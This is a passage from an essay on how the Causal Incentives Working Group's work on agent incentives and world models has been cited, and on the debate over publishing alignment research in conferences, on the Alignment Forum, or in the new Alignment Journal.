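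Cifuentes's proof also works for a less general agent. The original proof requires an agent that can handle goals as complicated as "at most 15 times in 50", which covers about 3.7 trillion sequences of successes and failures. His version uses goals that combine only two sequences, and the error shrinks faster as the sequences get longer.

He works at Dovetail Research, a group that studies agent foundations, with money from the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency. His introduction is about what agents can do and what they need to know, and it doesn't discuss risk.

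*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on building more capable agents, also cites the 2025 theorem as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary" for general agents. The researchers train a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, so that the model can serve as a simulator or become part of the agent itself.

The theorem supports this project less than the citation suggests. It implies that any sufficiently general agent contains a world model, however its developers trained it, even if they trained it only to act. Experiments would have to determine whether explicitly training a world model is a better way to build such an agent.

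### Which fields use the work

The early users of CIDs were safety researchers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues list six works that had already benefited from the diagrams, on subjects such as redirecting an agent, limiting its ambition and preventing reward tampering. Three are by members of the group, and the others are by Armstrong and colleagues, by Holtman, and by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter.

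The table compares these works with the three later projects by outsiders described above, counting Ceriscioli and Mohan's papers as one.

| Work | Year | What it takes from the group | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers by Everitt and colleagues | 2019 | CIDs | AI safety |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 2020 | CIDs | AI safety |
| Holtman | 2020 | CIDs | AI safety |
| Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter | 2020 | CIDs | AI safety |
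| Langlois and Everitt | 2021 | CIDs | AI safety |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | 2025 | CIDs and the ICLR theorem | Causal discovery |
| Cifuentes | 2026 | The 2025 theorem | Theory of agents |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | 2026 | The 2025 theorem | Language-model agents |

The later projects do not follow the early pattern, but nine works are too few to show how citations as a whole divide between fields. Everitt and colleagues also chose their six examples to show that CIDs help with incentive problems, so one would expect a list full of safety research. The later projects build mainly on theorems about world models, which interest anyone who wants to build or understand capable agents. The change may therefore reflect what the group was proving by then, and safety researchers may still be the main users of its incentive concepts.

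The reception of *Discovering Agents* is harder to judge. The ICLR paper uses the account of agents as systems that adapt from *Discovering Agents*, but Richens and Everitt helped write both papers, so this citation isn't evidence of outside interest.

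## Arguments about where alignment research should be published

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to publish in academic venues, on an open forum or in a new journal of their own. The Causal Incentives Working Group could publish both at AI conferences and on the Alignment Forum because the conferences accept its theorems. The choice is harder for researchers whose work fits no conference.

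### The case for academic papers

David Krueger, who works on AI safety in a university computer science department, has urged alignment researchers outside universities and the large AI companies to publish in machine-learning venues. By his account, they answered that this was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. He replied that they were missing people they didn't know, including some with useful expertise, and that progress in AI was making machine-learning researchers take its risks more seriously. They then said they lacked the skill and the time to write such papers. Krueger concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and assess.

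He also offered a cynical explanation for their reluctance. If researchers don't publish, people who want to work on the subject have to approach them, and nobody more experienced shows that the work is wrong or out of date. One reader objected that anyone can follow a link and read a forum post. Another thought boredom was a more likely motive, since researchers who dislike formatting and revising papers may exaggerate the burden.

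Other supporters argued that review improves the work. One, who writes for both academic and forum readers, said that writing reviewed papers required clearer thinking, and that reviewers would quickly recognize that some forum research repeated work its authors had never heard of. Another had shown forum articles to machine-learning researchers, who sometimes couldn't tell what the claims meant, let alone whether they were wrong. There is also an economic argument that authors who weigh only their own gains will publish too little, because they do the work of publishing while most of the benefit goes to those who build on their research.

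Reviewers can also catch errors that casual readers would miss. In the comments on *Online discussion is better than prepublication*, a 2017 essay by Wei Dai, one author recalled that two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in an article. The journal made each reviewer look for flaws and write a couple of pages, and the author suspected that they would have ignored the article if it had just appeared online.

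The working group's papers support Krueger's point about unknown readers. Ceriscioli and Mohan built on the ICLR theorem, which had no companion post. But they were mainly interested in causal discovery, so although academic publication led new people to work on the mathematics, it didn't clearly draw them into alignment research.

The group also overlooked some earlier work in its first two years. In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues wrote that no graphical criterion for intervention incentives existed, but in their AAAI paper two years later they cited an incomplete one from 1986. An AAAI reviewer may have told them about it, but they could also have found it themselves or heard of it from a colleague. AAAI does not publish its reviews, so readers can't check whether a reviewer did.

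### The case for open discussion

The fullest reply to Krueger came from a researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment. In two years of full-time work, the researcher had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, did not plan to write any soon, and had nothing that would fit a machine-learning conference. The researcher argued that for some projects, preparing a conference paper would at least halve the time left for solving problems and explaining the results to other specialists, and that the loss would be greater if the need to publish changed what people chose to study.

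The researcher compared alignment to climate modelling. They argued that climate modellers should spend most of their time working with each other, in their own jargon, because much important technical work is hard to explain to anyone else. They added that some people will always enjoy explaining the field to outsiders, and that university researchers who worry about AI risk already do this for alignment.

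Peer review doesn't guarantee readers either. The neuroscience researcher sometimes contacted a peer-reviewed paper's author and learned that nobody else except close collaborators and the referees seemed to have read it in detail. Another participant answered that few people are as good at approaching strangers. The researcher also had a doctorate, and newcomers without one may struggle to be taken seriously unless they have published.

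Carey's remark about PhDs is an example of the drawback the neuroscience researcher had in mind, but it doesn't show what the group would have studied if it had written only for the forum.

Dai argued more generally that readers can sort good research from bad without peer review, which its defenders say keeps academics from drowning in work by cranks and incompetents. On LessWrong, Dai judged articles in his own specialty directly and used votes and comments to decide which others deserved attention. Every specialist there can see all the new work in a field, and only one of them has to recognise a promising idea and point it out to the rest. Commenters also have a reason to be careful, because their comments are public.

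An academic replied that sorting good posts from bad took so much effort that he had given up. A regular LessWrong contributor said that posting something and getting no response is very discouraging, while publications and citations at least reward people for research. Dai agreed that status motivates people, himself included, but feared that a community that rewarded academic publication would soon count papers for their own sake. He preferred a variety of research institutions with different habits, and specifically opposed making academic publication a condition of funding, a requirement Krueger later recommended.

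### Safety questions and depth of criticism

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) adds that conference reviewers probably give useful comments, but not the ones an alignment researcher would give. The reviewers look at a paper's relevance to machine learning and may ignore whether its method would make a powerful system safe.

Readers can check only half of this comparison for the group's papers. Reviewers accepted openly safety-related work on delicate variables, shutdown and deception, but acceptance doesn't show whether they examined the safety claims or only the proofs. On the forum, Armstrong, Gorman and Holtman clearly examined the safety claims. A fair comparison would need the AAAI and UAI reviews of the same papers.

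Forum comments varied widely in depth. Kosoy's question about equilibria and Dalcy's list of assumptions were as careful as most conference reviews, but each depended on one reader who happened to be interested. The 2022 AAAI paper on the value of information has one of the group's hardest proofs but no companion post, so forum readers had no obvious place to discuss it. AAAI would normally have assigned at least three reviewers to read it.

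Familiarity with the group also contributed to the public objections from Carey, Armstrong and Holtman, who had all given it feedback beforehand. Their objections show that experts can criticize research in public, but they are weaker evidence that an unknown author would get the same attention.

### How long each route took

Speed is the advantage that supporters of forums mention most often. The dates for three of the group's papers show when readers could first see each version:

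| Paper | Preprint | Group's forum post | Formal publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Incentives* | Early February 2021 | June 2021 | AAAI proceedings, 18 May 2021 |
| *Discovering Agents* | 17 August 2022 | 18 August 2022 | *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023 |
| *Robust agents learn causal world models* | February 2024 | None | ICLR, May 2024 |

*Discovering Agents* fits the argument best. An explanation appeared on the forum one day after the preprint, and readers could question the authors there immediately. The journal version came at least four months later, and possibly more than a year.

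*Agent Incentives* followed a different order. Its preprint appeared about five months after AAAI's submission deadline, and the group's forum post came last, a month after the proceedings. The forum had no explanation of the ICLR paper until Dalcy posted one in December 2024, ten months after the preprint.

All three preprints came out before formal publication, so readers willing to read a full paper gained little time from the forum. A post could still bring quicker public criticism, as it did for *Discovering Agents*. The dates don't measure how long reviewers took. Review may have caused part of the wait for the *Agent Incentives* preprint, but the authors could have released it when they submitted the paper.

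Several of Krueger's readers suggested preprints as a compromise, since a preprint gives outsiders a citable paper without the delay of review. But arXiv's moderators had rejected some hastily converted forum posts, and one writer had to substantially rewrite and expand two pieces to make them proper preprints. A preprint also brings less feedback than a reviewed paper, unless its author submits it to a journal as well.

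### Who can take part in the forum

Researchers may find it harder to post on the Alignment Forum than to publish at a conference. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), an interpretability researcher complained that the forum had refused him membership after a long and opaque process. He and Owen Shen had spent about eight months on a post that summarised 70 papers. He found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it with other researchers there, than to get this post onto the forum.

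He objected mainly to the lack of any way to meet the high standard. Anyone can submit a paper to a conference and receive a decision, but an outsider to the forum had to post on LessWrong and hope that a member would notice. Other researchers might also find it odd that they had to post on a site about rationality to join an alignment forum. He worried that the forum would look like an old boys' club because membership depended on trust.

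In the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the forum's team said that it accepted almost no applications and was open about this. The team compared members to a conference committee or a journal's editors, whose positions are also hard for outsiders to get. It compared submitting a paper to posting on LessWrong, which anyone can do and where people reply at once. Authors could also message the team and get an answer about promotion within 24 hours. One or two people a month did this, and the team said it could handle ten times as many.

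The team had considered the complainant's work and decided it fell short, but admitted it might have a blind spot about interpretability. It rejected his idea of trial memberships because people who lost access at the end would be angry. It would have needed two or three more full-time staff to explain every refusal to promote a post or comment.

This answers the complaint about submission better than the one about participation. A conference author whose paper is accepted can talk to the other authors as an equal, while a non-member whose post reaches the forum still needs someone to promote each of their comments. For example, Roman Leventov's long critique of *Discovering Agents* stayed on LessWrong, so anyone who read only the forum missed it. Everitt and other members could post directly, so the group's experience is a poor guide to how hard the forum is to enter.

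### The journal proposal of 2021

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* proposes formal review by people who care about alignment. The editors would come from each large alignment organisation and perhaps include some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would work in a different part of the field. Submissions would have to explain how the research helps to align AI and include a separate document on any dangers of publishing it.

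Papers, reviews and reviewers' names would all be public. The author argued that anonymity does not work in a small field. By the end of a doctorate, the author could identify most of the reviewers who knew enough to criticise a paper in depth. Public reviews would also help people without good connections, because much of the best criticism in alignment was in private documents shared only among acquaintances.

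Most of the objections were about prestige. One commenter pointed to an existing journal on artificial general intelligence that had published some safety work, and said safety researchers assumed its papers probably weren't worth reading or sent it work they couldn't place elsewhere. Another thought a separate journal would isolate alignment from the rest of AI and do little for anyone's academic career. A third saw a paradox in that alignment researchers often choose subjects precisely because academia gives no credit for them, and move on if a subject becomes prestigious.

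The most detailed reply came from a commenter called Ryan, probably Ryan Carey of the working group, who judged the size of the field by comparing it with causal inference. He argued that a journal exists mainly to certify quality, and that a new one would have too little standing to do so. He also thought NeurIPS and AAAI were becoming more receptive to safety work. They had introduced keywords for AI safety, so a paper could expect reviewers who were neutral or even mildly sympathetic on average. About ten safety papers had appeared in the previous year, and their authors would soon be reviewing others under the same keywords. He conceded that some very good work was still hard to publish and that researchers felt pressure to choose more conventional topics, but he considered this acceptable.

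Ryan expected the balance to change within about three years. He said he would be persuaded if the field published three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference did then, a few well-known professors wanted to edit the journal, more than 20 excellent papers a year were failing to get into leading venues (compared with about two at the time), and there was a real chance that somebody else would start a worse journal.

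The group's five AAAI papers in 2021 and 2022 fit his description of friendlier reviewers but cannot confirm it. Some of the papers would have interested reviewers with no sympathy for safety, and it is unknown whether other submissions were rejected.

In *Review AI Alignment posts*, the forum's team reported that many researchers wanted more review in the field, but it hesitated to create an official process while alignment had so few shared standards of quality. One researcher doubted that reviews on the forum would attract people from outside its culture, who might expect the forum to judge their work by one faction's standards.

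### Changes at the conferences

AAAI opened a special track for AI alignment at its 2025 conference and ran it again in 2026. A track makes it easier to match papers with reviewers who know the subject, which keywords had done only roughly. None of the group's known papers from those years appeared at AAAI, so its work provides no evidence on whether the track changed how reviewers assess alignment papers.

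Researchers outside alignment are also dissatisfied with conference review. In October 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of the Reinforcement Learning Conference, replaced the conference's single yearly deadline with submissions throughout the year. Under the old system, the organisers had to assign all reviewers at once, so they often chose people for their availability rather than their expertise. Some papers also needed more discussion than the timetable allowed. Authors will still present accepted papers at the conference.

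### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors of a new journal that resembles the one proposed in 2021. In *An alignment journal features and policies* (April 2026), the journal's founders argued that existing venues left a gap. They said that traditional journals were slow and often lacked knowledge of the alignment literature. They also said that machine-learning conferences focused too much on short-term capabilities and relied on rushed reviewers, and that workshops did not offer formal publication. They considered forums extremely fast but thought that only the most popular work there was likely to get deep expert review.

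They chose a journal over a conference to spare authors the wait for a yearly deadline and to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. A conference usually draws its reviewers from its own authors. Recruiting more widely also partly addresses the worry that a separate journal would isolate the field.

The founders treat reviewers' time as scarce and plan to pay for it. Under one suggested scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, or twice that for an excellent review. They would get another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline, and $300 for a summary for readers. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500.

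The pay scale doesn't count appendices, which matters for papers like the group's. A reviewer would earn $280 for an ordinary review of the nine-page *Agent Incentives*, with nothing extra for checking the proofs in its appendices. The founders expected long appendices to cause problems and said they might change how they count pages.

The summary, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract, appears with the published paper. In it, a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who would benefit from reading it. Authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. If a reviewer of the ICLR paper had noticed the assumptions that Dalcy identified seven months after the conference, readers could have learned about them from such a summary when the paper was published.

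Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. The founders hoped this would allow frank criticism without letting careless reviewers escape all responsibility. They admitted that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. They had tried payments and summaries at a 2025 conference, which cost about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers rarely clashed over the summaries. First reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors.

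*The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026) names an editorial board that decides which papers to accept. Its eight members include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Vanessa Kosoy, who had questioned the working group about equilibria. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, the group's most thorough critic, and Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna, who have both co-written papers with Everitt. Advisers do not normally handle papers. The board partly meets Ryan's condition about well-known professors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year.

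Much of the group's research fits the journal's scope, which includes theories of agency and incentives. The journal also lists causal inference among its priority fields for connecting with alignment. A submission's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem about graphical criteria easily meets this standard, as would a proof that some training method cannot guarantee honesty. The journal also invites counterexamples to claimed guarantees, so a developed version of Armstrong and Gorman's mace example could qualify. An evaluation of language models would also need a theoretical or conceptual advance.

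A rule on earlier publication could affect *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the group's long manuscript, which has no known journal version. The editors consider extended conference papers only if the additions are substantial. New theoretical results may be enough, but proofs left out of the conference paper are not. The manuscript's sections on impact incentives and on several decisions look like new theoretical results, though reviewers would have to decide.

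At first the editors invited selected authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. That day, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Researchers could volunteer for the remaining places.

One of the four was Cifuentes's extension of the group's 2025 theorem, which had been assigned one of its two reviewers. The editors hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission, which would be much faster than AAAI published *Agent Incentives*.
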